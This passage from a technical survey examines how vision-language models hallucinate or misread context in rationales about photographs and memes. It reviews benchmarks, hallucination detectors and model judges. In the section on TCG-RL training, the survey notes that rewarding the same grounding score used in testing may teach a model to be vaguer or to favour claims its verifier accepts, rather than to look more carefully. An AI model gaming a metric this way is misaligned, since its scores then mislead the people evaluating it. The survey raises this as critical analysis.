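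The main difficulty was therefore establishing the context, not comparing it with the caption. In a sample of the 5Pils-OOC results, Tonglet and colleagues traced 57.1% of the errors to wrong context items, 36.9% to missing ones, and only 1.2% to Llama 3 reasoning badly from the right context. A third of the errors came from false Wikipedia matches, a problem that was worst for African and South Asian photographs.

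Writing the context down also helped by itself. On a sample of NewsCLIPpings, COVE caught 89.8% of the false captions when Llama 3 received the seven items and 60.7% when it received the raw evidence. In a study with six students, three used COVE's context for 30 photographs to judge new captions, and their accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6%. The other three received explanations from SNIFFER, an existing system that points out inconsistencies, and improved from 38.9% to 60.0%. The photographs came from cases where the systems had already caught a false caption, so the contexts may have been better than usual.

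COVE depends heavily on reverse image search, which often finds nothing. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) looked for related news articles instead. They first tested five newer open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on *New York Times* photographs with no other evidence. The models gave the exact location for 16.0% to 32.5% of the photographs but the exact date for at most 3.2%, so a precise date based on the picture alone is nearly always a guess.

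Adding three retrieved articles raised the share of locations the best model identified exactly from 32.5% to 35.5%, and the share of dates from 3.2% to 4.8%. In a sample of 50 photographs, however, adding the articles corrected five wrong locations and made six correct ones wrong. An article about a similar event can supply a wrong location that fits everything in the picture.

### Four parts of a meme's meaning

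With memes, the missing context is often a character or a story. MemeBench contains 1,253 Chinese and English memes, many of them about anime, comics and games. Wang and colleagues divide a full explanation into four parts, which they call VIKR. For the meme of the official with the Oscar, these would be:

- **Visual clues:** an ancient Chinese official is holding an Oscar statuette.
- **Identity links:** he is Zhuge Liang, and the dead man is Zhou Yu.
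- **Knowledge units:** Zhuge Liang publicly mourned Zhou Yu.
- **Reasoning mechanisms:** the film award implies that he was acting.

Each part has a short checklist, and a model passes that part only if its explanation covers every item. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1 both had to agree that an item was covered. Their joint verdicts agreed with human ones almost as well as two people agreed with each other. These are the results for four of the 26 models tested, from the image alone:

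| Model | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 33.3% | 30.2% | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (8B) | 18.8% | 9.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Every model did better on visual clues than on knowledge. The gap ranged from 14.6 to 29.0 percentage points and was 22.6 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 had the smallest gap, but only because it covered so few of the visual clues, so its small gap is not a sign of good performance.

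Gemini-3.1-Pro also converted the human explanations into the four-part format and was one of the two judges, which may have raised its score. The ranking hardly changed with either judge alone, so this is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

VIKR measures what an explanation leaves out. A model that writes nothing about Zhuge Liang and one that invents a political plot both fail on knowledge, but only the second puts the scene in a false context. The gap therefore shows where models risk inaccurate contextualisation, but not how often it occurs.

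### Looking up the reference

If knowledge is the weak point, a search should help. Wang and colleagues built a method called KAR, in which the model first lists the text, visible clues and possible names in a meme. The program matches these against a database of characters and other cultural references, and uses the matches to search the web. The model then explains the meme from the image and the search results. These are the changes for the four models that they studied most closely, in percentage points except where marked:

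| Model | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | All four parts | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −2.5 | +5.7 | +4.1 | 60.3% → 63.9% | 26.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.4 | +6.4 | +5.0 | 40.9% → 47.8% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −0.2 | +6.0 | +4.9 | 37.9% → 45.3% | 20.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | −9.0 | +2.1 | +4.7 | 14.5% → 19.7% | 9.2% | 18.1% |

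All four models gained knowledge and lost some visual coverage. An ordinary web search without the database produced the same trade-off, but repaired fewer explanations and broke more. It left Gemini-3.1-Pro's overall score almost unchanged at 60.6%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the retrieved text crowds out details from the image. An explanation can lose marks just by using its words on the background story, so the lower visual scores don't necessarily mean that the models misread the pictures. The loss still matters for a rationale, because a reader who learns all about Zhuge Liang but isn't told what in the picture identifies him has less to check.

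### Finding meanings that aren't there

Zhou and colleagues studied a different risk, that a model is biased towards finding a hidden meaning in every meme. They prompted eight models from the Aya, Gemma and Qwen families to detect irony, metaphor and other figurative meanings, and to explain their answers. One collection included 495 memes in which its annotators had found none of six types of figurative meaning. The largest model of each family still assigned between one and three types to most of these memes.

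This expectation can lead a model to invent an intention. One meme combines a determined-looking baby with the words "Planning Like A Boss", and the annotators took it as sincere encouragement. Gemma-12B labelled it sarcastic because the baby's expression contrasted with "the often chaotic reality of planning", although nothing in the meme refers to chaos.

Two people rated the models' explanations of 90 memes from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. The explanations scored highest on covering the text in the meme. Most models scored lowest on conveying what the person who posted it meant, and three of the eight averaged below 2 on this criterion. Zhou and colleagues attribute most mismatches to visual details that the models missed or misread. In one picture, water spills before it reaches a glass, which represents failing to absorb information, but the models overlooked the spill and wrote about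 learning.

The cause of a wrong interpretation depends on the meme as well as the model. This result seems to conflict with MemeBench, where knowledge was the weaker part, because Wang and colleagues chose memes that require cultural knowledge, whereas anyone who noticed the spilled water could work out its meaning.

Some explanations were convincing even though the models' labels didn't match the annotators'. Annotators had labelled two memes "not sarcastic", but Gemma-27B identified mockery in one and Qwen-72B in the other. Both raters agreed that these explanations met all seven criteria, including support from the meme's content. These two selected examples show that a rationale can contradict the annotators' label without being hallucinated, though they can't show how common this is.

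### Does the surrounding post help?

People seldom see a meme by itself, and the post around it should help a model choose the right context. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joke about "stack" and "heap", which are technical terms on a programmers' forum but ordinary words elsewhere.

Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, tested this on 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo. Some of the memes look harmless until one reads the post. Eight models classified each meme with and without its post, named the kind of hate involved, and gave a short reason. In the table, the category score is an F1 averaged over eight kinds of hate, and ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference rationale. The arrows run from the meme alone to the meme with its post:

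| Model | Hateful or not (accuracy) | Category score | Rationale (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 53.7% → 53.7% | 32.9 → 35.6 | 4.3 → 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 66.5% → 59.5% | 32.9 → 44.8 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 76.7% → 77.1% | 69.0 → 64.5 | 8.7 → 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 76.2% → 74.8% | 62.0 → 58.3 | 3.7 → 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 90.3% → 86.5% | 65.5 → 59.6 | 7.2 → 6.6 |
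| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 86.8% → 86.0% | 68.2 → 62.5 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% → 85.5% | 60.9 → 53.4 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Gemini-3 | 67.0% → 73.4% | 64.6 → 59.7 | 11.6 → 13.1 |

Giving models the post improved accuracy for only two of them and lowered the category score for six. The two whose category score did not fall are both LLaVA models, but their results are doubtful. The paper prints identical category figures for them when they had only the meme, to the second decimal place, so at least one set may be a copying error. The smaller LLaVA also called every meme hateful, with or without the post, so its accuracy of 53.7% is the share of hateful memes in the collection.

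In several other models, the post mainly changed how readily they called a meme hateful. The larger LLaVA identified 98.0% of the hateful memes without the post and 44.8% with it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 80.1% to 89.5%, but more of the memes it labelled hateful were not. A post's tone can make a model more or less likely to call a meme hateful without helping it understand the meme.

Xing and colleagues conclude that posts may help newer models write rationales, but the evidence is thin, since ROUGE rose for only three of the eight models. The reference rationales are also very short phrases, such as "mock a religious group", so a correct but longer explanation could share few words with them. BERTScore, which compares meanings, stayed between 95 and 98 for every model in both conditions and hardly distinguishes good reasons from bad ones.

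Another weakness is that three models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, proposed the labels before people reviewed them. Qwen2.5-VL then achieved the highest accuracy in the test, perhaps partly because its own proposals had influenced the answer key.

### When readers disagree about the context

A date or place has one right answer, even when readers disagree about it. If one reader places an evacuation in Kabul and another in the Philippines, they need better evidence, and until they have it, a rationale should describe the location as uncertain. The intention behind a meme is harder to settle because often only the person who posted it knows. A meme may also have several defensible meanings for its audience, depending on where people see it and what they already know.

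The amount of disagreement also depends on which memes researchers choose. In the collection with the 495 non-figurative memes, the annotators' agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For MemeBench, two people wrote new explanations for 150 memes without seeing the originals, and 98.0% of the originals were fully or partly compatible with the new ones. Wang and colleagues had kept only memes whose meaning could be stated explicitly. Zhao and colleagues' annotators usually agreed about why someone had posted a meme, but the researchers still warn that interpretations depend on an annotator's background, and all six of their annotators were doctoral students.

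*Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) handles conflicting readings of Chinese memes by giving a model a harmful and a non-harmful interpretation side by side, along with background information. The model then has to make a clear decision and justify it. This makes the alternative harder to overlook, but the prompt doesn't allow the model to answer that both readings are reasonable.

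For a fair evaluation, researchers would need to collect several interpretations from people who know the relevant community, and ask each person what their interpretation is based on. A model's interpretation would then count as inaccurate contextualisation if the evidence contradicted it or nobody could find support for it, not merely because most annotators preferred another. The model's output should also include the assumption its interpretation depends on, because "Planning Like A Boss" is encouraging under a post about passing an exam but probably sarcastic under one about missing a flight.

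## Detecting hallucinated rationales

Whether a rationale counts as hallucinated depends partly on the rules its checkers follow. A model might write of the ironing photograph, "The man is ironing on a taxi in New York in 2015, probably because he is late for work." A checker looking only for contradictions would accept the whole sentence, because nothing in the photograph rules out the city, the year or the motive. A checker looking for unsupported statements would reject the year, and perhaps the city and the motive too.

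### What annotators have to mark

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules for SHEEP, a benchmark released in August 2026 for hallucination detectors. It contains 20,000 answers to questions about pictures, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models, including LLaVA-NeXT, wrote 18,400 of them. For the other 1,600, people wrote 400 answers with deliberate mistakes, then corrected machine translations of them into the other languages. Three annotators normally read each answer, highlighted the hallucinated words and labelled each error as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text, a wrong count or something else.

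The annotators' guide defines a hallucination as content that the image doesn't support, including statements that are more specific than the image allows. It permits inferences from strong visible evidence. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, and a man can be called a teacher if he is standing in front of a class. Annotators can also accept a motive if the picture shows it, as when someone who looks sad is packing up an office beside a termination notice. Facts from outside the image don't count as support, so saying that an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand is a hallucination even if the photograph was taken there.

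The treatment of hedged statements is less clear. Mickus and colleagues write in the paper that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty, because uncertainty is desirable. The guide itself tells annotators to leave only the hedging words unmarked and to judge the claim behind them. The prompt for Gemma 3, a model that the researchers also used as a judge, defines hallucinations more narrowly, as statements that contradict the image, although one of its categories covers anything absent from the image. Applied to the sentence about the taxi, the three rules give different results:

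| Rule | "New York" | "2015" | "probably because he is late for work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only contradictions | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Mark unsupported statements unless hedged | Depends on how much a yellow taxi proves | Mark | Accept |
| Mark unsupported statements, hedged or not | Depends on how much a yellow taxi proves | Mark | Mark |

The same sentence can therefore have from zero to three errors, depending on the annotation rules. Mickus and colleagues didn't re-annotate their data under other rules, so SHEEP doesn't show how much the choice would change a model's hallucination rate.

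Annotators disagree even when they share a guide. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement about whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41 for answers drawn at random from the five models and 0.57 for the human-written answers. Some of that difference probably comes from the instructions to the writers, who had to include only one type of mistake per answer and make it discoverable without a web search. The second requirement would have excluded many of the disputed outside facts.

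The annotators differed even more about which words to mark. One French answer wrongly described a black sheep as grazing, with its head lowered. One annotator highlighted four short passages, another two longer ones, and the third the entire answer, although all three labelled the error an invention. A detector that marks individual words can therefore score lower for choosing different boundaries from the annotators.

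### Checking one claim at a time

FaithScore, which Liqiang Jing and colleagues published in 2024, tests separate claims instead of highlighted words. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, applied it to rationales in three steps:

1. A language model splits the rationale into clauses and separates descriptions from analysis.
2. It breaks each description into atomic facts, each making one claim about an object, a relation, a colour, a number or another attribute.
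3. A vision-language model receives each fact with the image and answers yes or no.

Qwen3-32B carried out the first two steps without the image, and Qwen3-VL-32B carried out the third. The visual evidence score (VES) is the share of facts that pass:

VES = supported facts / all facts checked

An example is this short invented rationale about the ironing photograph: "A man is ironing on the back of a yellow taxi while two dogs watch him. He must be late for work, which makes the scene funny."

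| Atomic fact | Type | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a man | Object | Yes |
| There is a taxi | Object | Yes |
| The taxi is yellow | Colour | Yes |
| The man is ironing on the back of the taxi | Relation | Yes |
| There are dogs | Object | No |
| There are two dogs | Number | No |
| The dogs are watching the man | Relation | No |

The VES is 4/7, or 57%. The invented dogs count as three unsupported facts because the model also gave their number and described what they were doing. Without the word "two", the score would rise to 4/6, or 67%, although the model would still have invented the dogs. A model could also score 100% by writing only that there is a man. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between rationales of similar length and detail.

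The claim that the man is late for work doesn't affect the score, because it is analysis rather than description and the first step removes it. VES can detect invented objects and wrong attributes, but it misses most cases of inaccurate contextualisation and can't show whether a true fact influenced the answer. The last step compares each fact only with the image. This works for memes with the words printed on them, but a fact taken correctly from a separate caption could fail this check.

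Whether a rationale counts as hallucinated also depends on how outside facts are treated. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a rationale about a still from the television comedy *Red Dwarf* names Chris Barrie as the actor playing Rimmer. They list this as a hallucination because the image contains no actor credit, although Barrie did play Rimmer. In another example, they reject a model's identification of a character as Nathan Drake because the character is Thanos from the Avengers films, a correction that itself relies on outside knowledge. A strict rule against outside facts would reject both names, while a rule based on truth would reject only Nathan Drake.

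### When the attribution is wrong

Wang and colleagues were studying safety guards, which are models that decide whether content is harmful. A guard can describe a meme correctly but give the wrong reason for calling it harmful or harmless, so they added a safety attribution score (SAS):

SAS = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + mis-attribution) / 3

Each term is an error rate. Over-flagging means finding an unsupported harm in a harmless meme, and under-flagging means explaining away a real harm. Mis-attribution means correctly calling a meme harmful but naming the wrong target, kind of harm or stance. On one collection of memes, Qwen3-VL-8B's rates were 10.4% for over-flagging, 1.3% for under-flagging and 14.3% for mis-attribution. These average 8.7%, which gives an SAS of 91.3%.

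To separate these errors from visual ones, Wang and colleagues calculated SAS only for rationales with no visual hallucination. A language model judged each rationale without access to the meme and had to treat every visual fact as true.

The instructions to this judge are more lenient than the formulas in the paper. Under the formula, a guard over-flags whenever it calls a harmless meme harmful and names a harm, but the judge counts this as an error only if no reasonable reader could accept the guard's interpretation. The judge counts under-flagging only if the rationale describes something clearly harmful, such as a slur, and then dismisses it, so a rationale that never mentions the slur passes. This leniency is sensible for memes with several defensible meanings, but because of it, a high SAS doesn't show that a guard notices most harms.

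### Better verdicts with worse grounding

The memes came from four collections. Harm-C has 3,544 memes about COVID-19, Harm-P has 3,552 about US politics, MAMI has 11,000 for research on misogyny, and PrideMM has 5,063 about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. Wang and colleagues ran five Qwen models and no LLaVA model. The simplest method, Direct CoT, prompted the model to describe the meme, explain whether it was harmful and give a verdict.

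They compared this with eight more elaborate methods. U-CoT+ turns the meme into a written description and reasons from the description. MIND derives rules from similar memes and has two copies of the model debate the verdict. ALARM works out its own warning signs from memes that are easy to classify. The other five (Visual CoT, DyFo, ZoomEye, DeepEyes and Thyme) let the model crop or zoom in on parts of the image.

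With the simple prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had an average VES of 76.7% across the four collections, and the 32-billion-parameter version had 74.5%. For both models, the verifier therefore rejected about a quarter of the visual facts in a typical rationale. Errors about attributes and relations were more common than errors about whether an object was present.

The more elaborate methods usually improved the verdicts without improving the grounding. On the smaller model, accuracy rose in 22 combinations of method and collection, and VES fell in 19 of those 22, although some of the changes were tiny. These are some of the larger changes from the simple prompt:

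| Method, model size and collection | Accuracy | VES | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-CoT+ (32B), Harm-C | 60.5% → 72.6% | 69.1% → 59.1% | 87.5% → 87.3% |
| MIND (32B), Harm-C | 60.5% → 68.6% | 69.1% → 55.6% | 87.5% → 82.9% |
| Thyme (7B), Harm-C | 66.4% → 78.9% | 73.3% → 71.4% | 80.7% → 79.9% |
| Thyme (7B), PrideMM | 60.2% → 74.6% | 75.7% → 77.5% | 72.7% → 65.3% |

U-CoT+ probably loses grounding because its final reasoning step uses only text, as GPT-4 did when it wrote LLaVA's training data. The verdict can still improve, since it may depend on one phrase in the meme, while the rationale makes many claims about the picture. Thyme had a different problem on PrideMM. It described the memes slightly more accurately but more often gave an unsupported or wrong account of the harm.

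Access to image tools didn't reliably help either. DyFo lets the model decide whether to use them, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL used them for only 21% to 28% of the memes in three collections. Only 12% to 15% of the memes received a focused crop, which Wang and colleagues generously defined as one covering less than 85% of the image.

The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. The verifier belongs to the same Qwen family as the models under test, so it may accept some of the mistakes it shares with them. ALARM also has the same accuracy for both model sizes on each of the four collections, which suggests a copying error or a reused run. Without ALARM, VES still falls in 16 of the 19 cases where accuracy improves.

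### Training against the score

Wang and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL with a method they call Tool-Contrastive Grounding Reinforcement Learning (TCG-RL). The untrained model first writes a rationale for each training meme without tools, and the researchers record its VES as a reference. During training, the model writes eight new responses to each meme and can crop, resize or rotate the image. It receives rewards for the right format, the right verdict and a well-grounded rationale, plus this comparison:

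- +1 if the new VES is clearly above the reference
- 0 if the two are about the same
- −1 if the new VES is clearly below the reference

The comparison raised VES considerably beyond what the other rewards achieved:

| Training | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple prompt) | 73.3% | 76.4% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 74.8% | 79.9% | 75.6% |
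| Thyme | 71.4% | 76.2% | 80.7% | 77.5% |
| TCG-RL without the comparison | 81.9% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| TCG-RL | 94.5% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of Thyme's on every collection. SAS improved by 0.2 to 10.1 points over the simple prompt, less than VES did.

These gains are hard to interpret because the training rewarded the same score that the test measured. The model may have learned to look more carefully, but it could also have learned to make fewer claims or to favour claims that the verifier accepts. As the paper defines it, the comparison doesn't measure whether a tool caused the improvement, so a response could earn the +1 just by being vaguer than the reference.

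In one of the printed examples, a meme shows a man holding a bottle of bleach, with captions presenting it as a medicine that kills the virus. Thyme misidentified the bottle as cough drops and called the meme harmless. The model trained with TCG-RL correctly called it harmful, but its rationale mentions only a "product", not bleach. The rationale contains no false object for VES to detect, but it omits the fact that makes the meme dangerous. Asking people to compare the two sets of rationales, or using a different verifier, would be a better test of the training.

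### Looking at the right part of the image

A model can also make a true statement while attending to the wrong part of the image. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tested this with 1,000 images and 31,433 masks, which outline the part of an image that supports a particular word. The words cover 3,011 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, actions and spatial relations. The paper uses "rationale" to mean the image region a model relies on, not a written explanation.

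Each model receives an image with a fixed caption that mentions the annotated concepts. For a word such as "belt", the researchers measure the model's attention to each part of the image and compare it with the mask. Pointing accuracy is the share of words for which the most-attended point lies inside the mask. Average precision (AP) measures how consistently the parts inside the mask receive more attention than the parts outside.

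Across 26 models, the highest pointing accuracy was 38.7% and the highest AP was 31.2%, compared with about 6% for random maps. Models often attended to only part of the right region. They missed the most for actions and relations, where the strongly attended area covered less than 5% of the mask on average. Training models to give the locations of objects in their answers raised AP by at most 0.2 points.

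VIGOR can reveal a true statement with doubtful visual support, which VES would accept. But it can't detect an invented object, because the fixed captions mention only concepts present in the image, and an absent object would have no mask. The two methods therefore look for almost opposite failures. Attention is also only a rough guide to what a model used. A model may attend to a region that makes no difference to its answer, or reasonably infer a belt from the clothes around it. Removing the region, as comprehensiveness and modality ablation do, gives more direct evidence.

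Across 16 models, VIGOR's AP score had a correlation of 0.70 with the average score on three hallucination benchmarks: POPE, HallusionBench and CRPE, which tests relations between objects. AP therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the benchmark scores. Newer models may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that directing attention to the right region would prevent hallucinations.

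Chen, Li and Peng did not score any LLaVA models, and their main test used captions that the models hadn't written. They chose images with many annotated concepts from existing collections and caution that the results may not carry over to medical scans or poor-quality photographs taken by users. The masks are reasonably reliable but not perfect. People approved 82.6% of a sample of the automatic annotation decisions.

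### Marking the false words

A moderator reading a long rationale needs to know which words are wrong. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains two models to mark false passages, assign each to one of 12 types and explain how to correct it. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Khayatan and colleagues used to study co-occurrence bias.

The nearly 30,000 training examples came from a base model's answers. Where an answer was correct, Gemini-3-Pro inserted errors. Where it was wrong, Gemini-3-Pro marked the errors already there. The researchers then trained two Qwen3-VL models, first on these examples and then with rewards for marking the right words and naming the right type. Part of the reward penalises the wrong number of marks:

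count reward = exp(−(n − m)² / m)

Here n is the number of passages the model marks and m is the number of real errors. If a rationale has two errors and the model marks three passages, the count reward is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. Even if two of those passages match the errors exactly, the model receives only 61% of the reward for location. This discourages marking everything.

On MHALO, a benchmark of 2,000 responses, the larger HalluScope model scored 64.0 out of 100 for overlap with the reference marks. The same model scored 36.9 before training, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 59.3. HalluScope did best on mathematics, scoring 79.1 on one set of problems, and worst on a set of image descriptions, scoring 47.2. Most rationales about photographs and memes are more like the image descriptions than the mathematics, so the average probably overstates HalluScope's usefulness for them.

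All four parts of MHALO come from collections that also supplied training examples, although Jin and colleagues removed duplicates. HalLoc, a separate benchmark of captions, is a better test of transfer. HalluScope found 89.1% of the errors there and named the right type for 71.0%, against 61.3% for Gemini-3-Pro. A detector can find most errors and still raise many false alarms.

HalluScope's explanations also helped LLaVA-1.5 correct its answers. After four rounds of feedback, its accuracy on the researchers' own set of questions rose from 33.0% to 50.3%. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 33.3% to 20.5%. Marking the hallucinations without giving their types or explaining them reduced that share only to 30.4%, and a general request to try again had no effect. Part of the gain may come from suggested corrections that contained the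 right answer. The corrected response would then be better grounded, but a reader couldn't learn from it why LLaVA gave its original answer.

### Signals inside the model

External checkers need a second model, which takes time and memory. Some detectors avoid this by using signals a model already produces as it writes, such as its confidence in each word or its attention to the image when generating that word. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on captions for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs.

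They compared the detectors with a rule that ignores both the picture and the caption's meaning and rates an object as more likely to be invented the later it appears. The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a detector ranks an invented object as more suspicious than a real one. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Word confidence | Best of the seven detectors | Position in caption |
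|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 72.4% | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 72.2% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 66.5% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 65.4% | 80.2% | 72.7% |

For both LLaVA models, a word's position divided by the caption's length predicted hallucination better than any detector. This fits the earlier finding that invented objects tend to appear late in long answers. In the two newer models, the best detectors beat position, so they seem to capture something beyond it.

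A detector's high score could still come from an object's position in the caption if the detector measures position indirectly. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by deleting the sentences before an object, which moved it towards the start of the caption. They also tried replacing those sentences with neutral text, which removed their meaning but kept the object late in the caption. Comparing the two versions showed how much of the change in a detector's score came from position alone. In the larger LLaVA-1.5, this share was about 20% for a detector that compares a word's internal vector with those of the image patches, but 93% and 98% for two that add up attention. One of these two adds up attention to earlier words in the caption, so its score tends to grow with the number of those words.

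Detectors that depend on position are less reliable when a model invents something early, and with one type of prompt they did little better than chance. This is a serious weakness for rationales, which can be very short. In "sunny, because the sun is big", the invented sun comes almost at the start. The tests also cover only objects in captions, so they don't show whether internal signals can detect an invented motive or event.

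Mickus and colleagues tested a broader detector on SHEEP. They adapted HalluShift++ to find any type of hallucination word by word, using internal signals from LLaVA-NeXT. On randomly chosen answers, it found 67% of the hallucinated tokens, but only 18% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. The original method works with larger chunks of text, so the adaptation may have made it less accurate.

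Internal signals may be more useful when combined. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding simple confidence measures to a group of stronger detectors improved a measure of precision by a relative 7.6%. But these detectors flag words without showing what is wrong, so a person or another model would still have to check the flagged words.

### Errors by model judges

Most of these methods rely on another model, and model judges miss false statements that people catch. In one example from RLHF-V, a dataset based on people's corrections of model responses, a response to a question about an image gave a number as "six", which the reference marks as an error. Jin and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Pro found nothing wrong with the response, while HalluScope marked the exact word. Gemini-3-Pro had also labelled HalluScope's training data, so some of those labels probably miss similar errors.

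The larger comparison in SHEEP shows that this isn't an isolated problem. Gemma 3 had to classify each answer as correct or as containing one of the five types of error, and Mickus and colleagues counted its label as right if at least one annotator had chosen it. Even so, it was right for only 57.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers and 45.9% of Qwen3-VL's, compared with 66.4% of the human-written ones. It missed many hallucinations in the randomly chosen answers, and the annotators found no error in many of the answers it had flagged for the preselected set. Its prompt emphasized contradictions, which may explain some of the misses but not the false alarms.

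Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model, but the judges may disagree. For VIGOR, three vision-language models chose among possible masks for a concept or rejected them all. They made the same choice only 18.3% of the time, so Chen, Li and Peng required two votes to accept a mask. Of the outcomes that people disagreed with, 55.8% were good masks that the judges had rejected and 44.2% were bad masks that they had accepted.

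By contrast, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, found that GPT-4o's judgments of model answers agreed with people's in 99% of 200 sampled cases. The questions were about photographs of optical illusions, such as what an object really was or why it looked misleading. GPT-4o had a much easier task than Gemma 3, because it only had to compare each answer with a correct one written by annotators. Explanations of why an illusion occurs also make up only about a fifth of the benchmark. If the sample had the same mix, only about 40 cases were explanations, and the 99% mostly measures how well GPT-4o judges simpler answers.

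A moderator checking a new meme has no reference answer, so the results from SHEEP better indicate what to expect. SHEEP can also help choose a judge. Mickus and colleagues ran ten models as judges in all four languages and compared their scores on human-written and model-written answers. The correlation was 0.92 for answers by LLaVA-NeXT and 0.71 for those by Qwen3-VL. A judge that does well on the human-written mistakes is therefore likely to be one of the better judges of LLaVA-NeXT's answers, though it may still miss many of their errors.

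## Systems that work from standardised definitions

A standardised definition is a fixed written statement of what a category includes and excludes, applied to every case. Without one, a model asked whether a meme is "hateful" has to supply its own meaning of the word, which may change from one meme to the next. Developers can put the definition in the prompt, train a model to apply it, or use it to judge the finished rationale. The definition determines which facts matter, but someone still has to check whether those facts are in the picture.

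### One photograph, with and without a definition

Suppose a website bans "dangerous stunts" and a moderator asks a model whether the ironing photograph shows one. Given only that label, the model might reply, "Yes. The man is ironing on a speeding taxi, and his suitcase could fall into the traffic," even though the photograph contains no suitcase. The moderator can't tell from this reply whether the speed, the iron or the suitcase made the scene count as a dangerous stunt.

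The website then writes the rule out: "Posts must not show a person riding on the outside of a moving vehicle on a public road." A post breaks the rule only if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | Evidence in the photograph | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A person is visible | A man with an iron | Yes |
| The person is on the outside of a vehicle | He is on the back of a taxi | Yes |
| The vehicle is on a public road | The taxi is in a city street | Yes |
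| The vehicle is moving | None that settles it | Unclear |

The model might now reply: "This doesn't clearly break the rule. The man is on the back of a taxi in a city street, with his suitcase beside him, but nothing shows that the taxi is moving." The verdict is better, and the moderator can check each condition. The reply still includes the invented suitcase because none of the four conditions concerns luggage.

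An invented detail does more harm when it supplies a missing condition. If the model wrote that the taxi's wheels were blurred, it would have false evidence of movement, and applying the rule correctly would then lead to the wrong verdict. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*. They asked InternVL2-8B whether a picture broke a rule against showing animals with slit throats, and it answered yes, although no throat was slit. They attribute the error to blood on the ground and on the animal's leg and feet, which would make it a case of co-occurrence bias. The rule was already clear, so a better definition wouldn't have helped.

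Long rules cause a different problem. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision misapplied a rule about bloody injuries that indicate imminent death to a picture that clearly showed no such thing. Wang and colleagues therefore built CLUE, which breaks rules into conditions much like those in the table:

1. A language model rates how objective each rule is and rewrites any rule that scores below 9 out of 10.
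2. A version of CLIP discards the rules that have little to do with the picture.
3. A language model splits each rule into conditions. For the rule about injuries, these are that a person or animal is visible, that the body has bloody injuries, and that the injuries seem to cause imminent death.
4. The vision-language model judges one condition at a time, and writes out its reasoning only if the quick judgement is uncertain.

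The quick judgement uses the probabilities of two possible replies:

condition score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

CLUE calculates this score with and without the image. If a condition scored 0.70 with the image and 0.65 without it, nearly all of the score would come from the language prior. When an object detector can find the main object, CLUE also compares the image with a copy that has the object removed. If "slit throat" still scored highly after the animal was removed, the blood around it would probably be responsible.

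With the large InternVL2-76B, CLUE reached 94.8% accuracy and caught 95.9% of the unsafe images. These figures measure only verdicts, and the quick judgements come without a written rationale. But CLUE uses a form of modality ablation before it accepts a condition, a check that a definition in an ordinary prompt doesn't provide.

### Early tests of definitions in the prompt

Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), in *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, tried eight prompts on LLaVA-1.5 and other models of the time. The prompts did or didn't include a definition, the words printed on the meme, and a request for an explanation of up to 30 words. The memes came from four collections on hate, misogyny, US politics and COVID-19. The scores below are averages of F1 over the two possible labels, weighted by the size of each collection. The arrows run from no definition to a definition:

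| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 35.3 → 45.8 | 55.5 → 57.9 |
| Label only, meme's words supplied | 41.0 → 56.8 | 53.7 → 62.0 |
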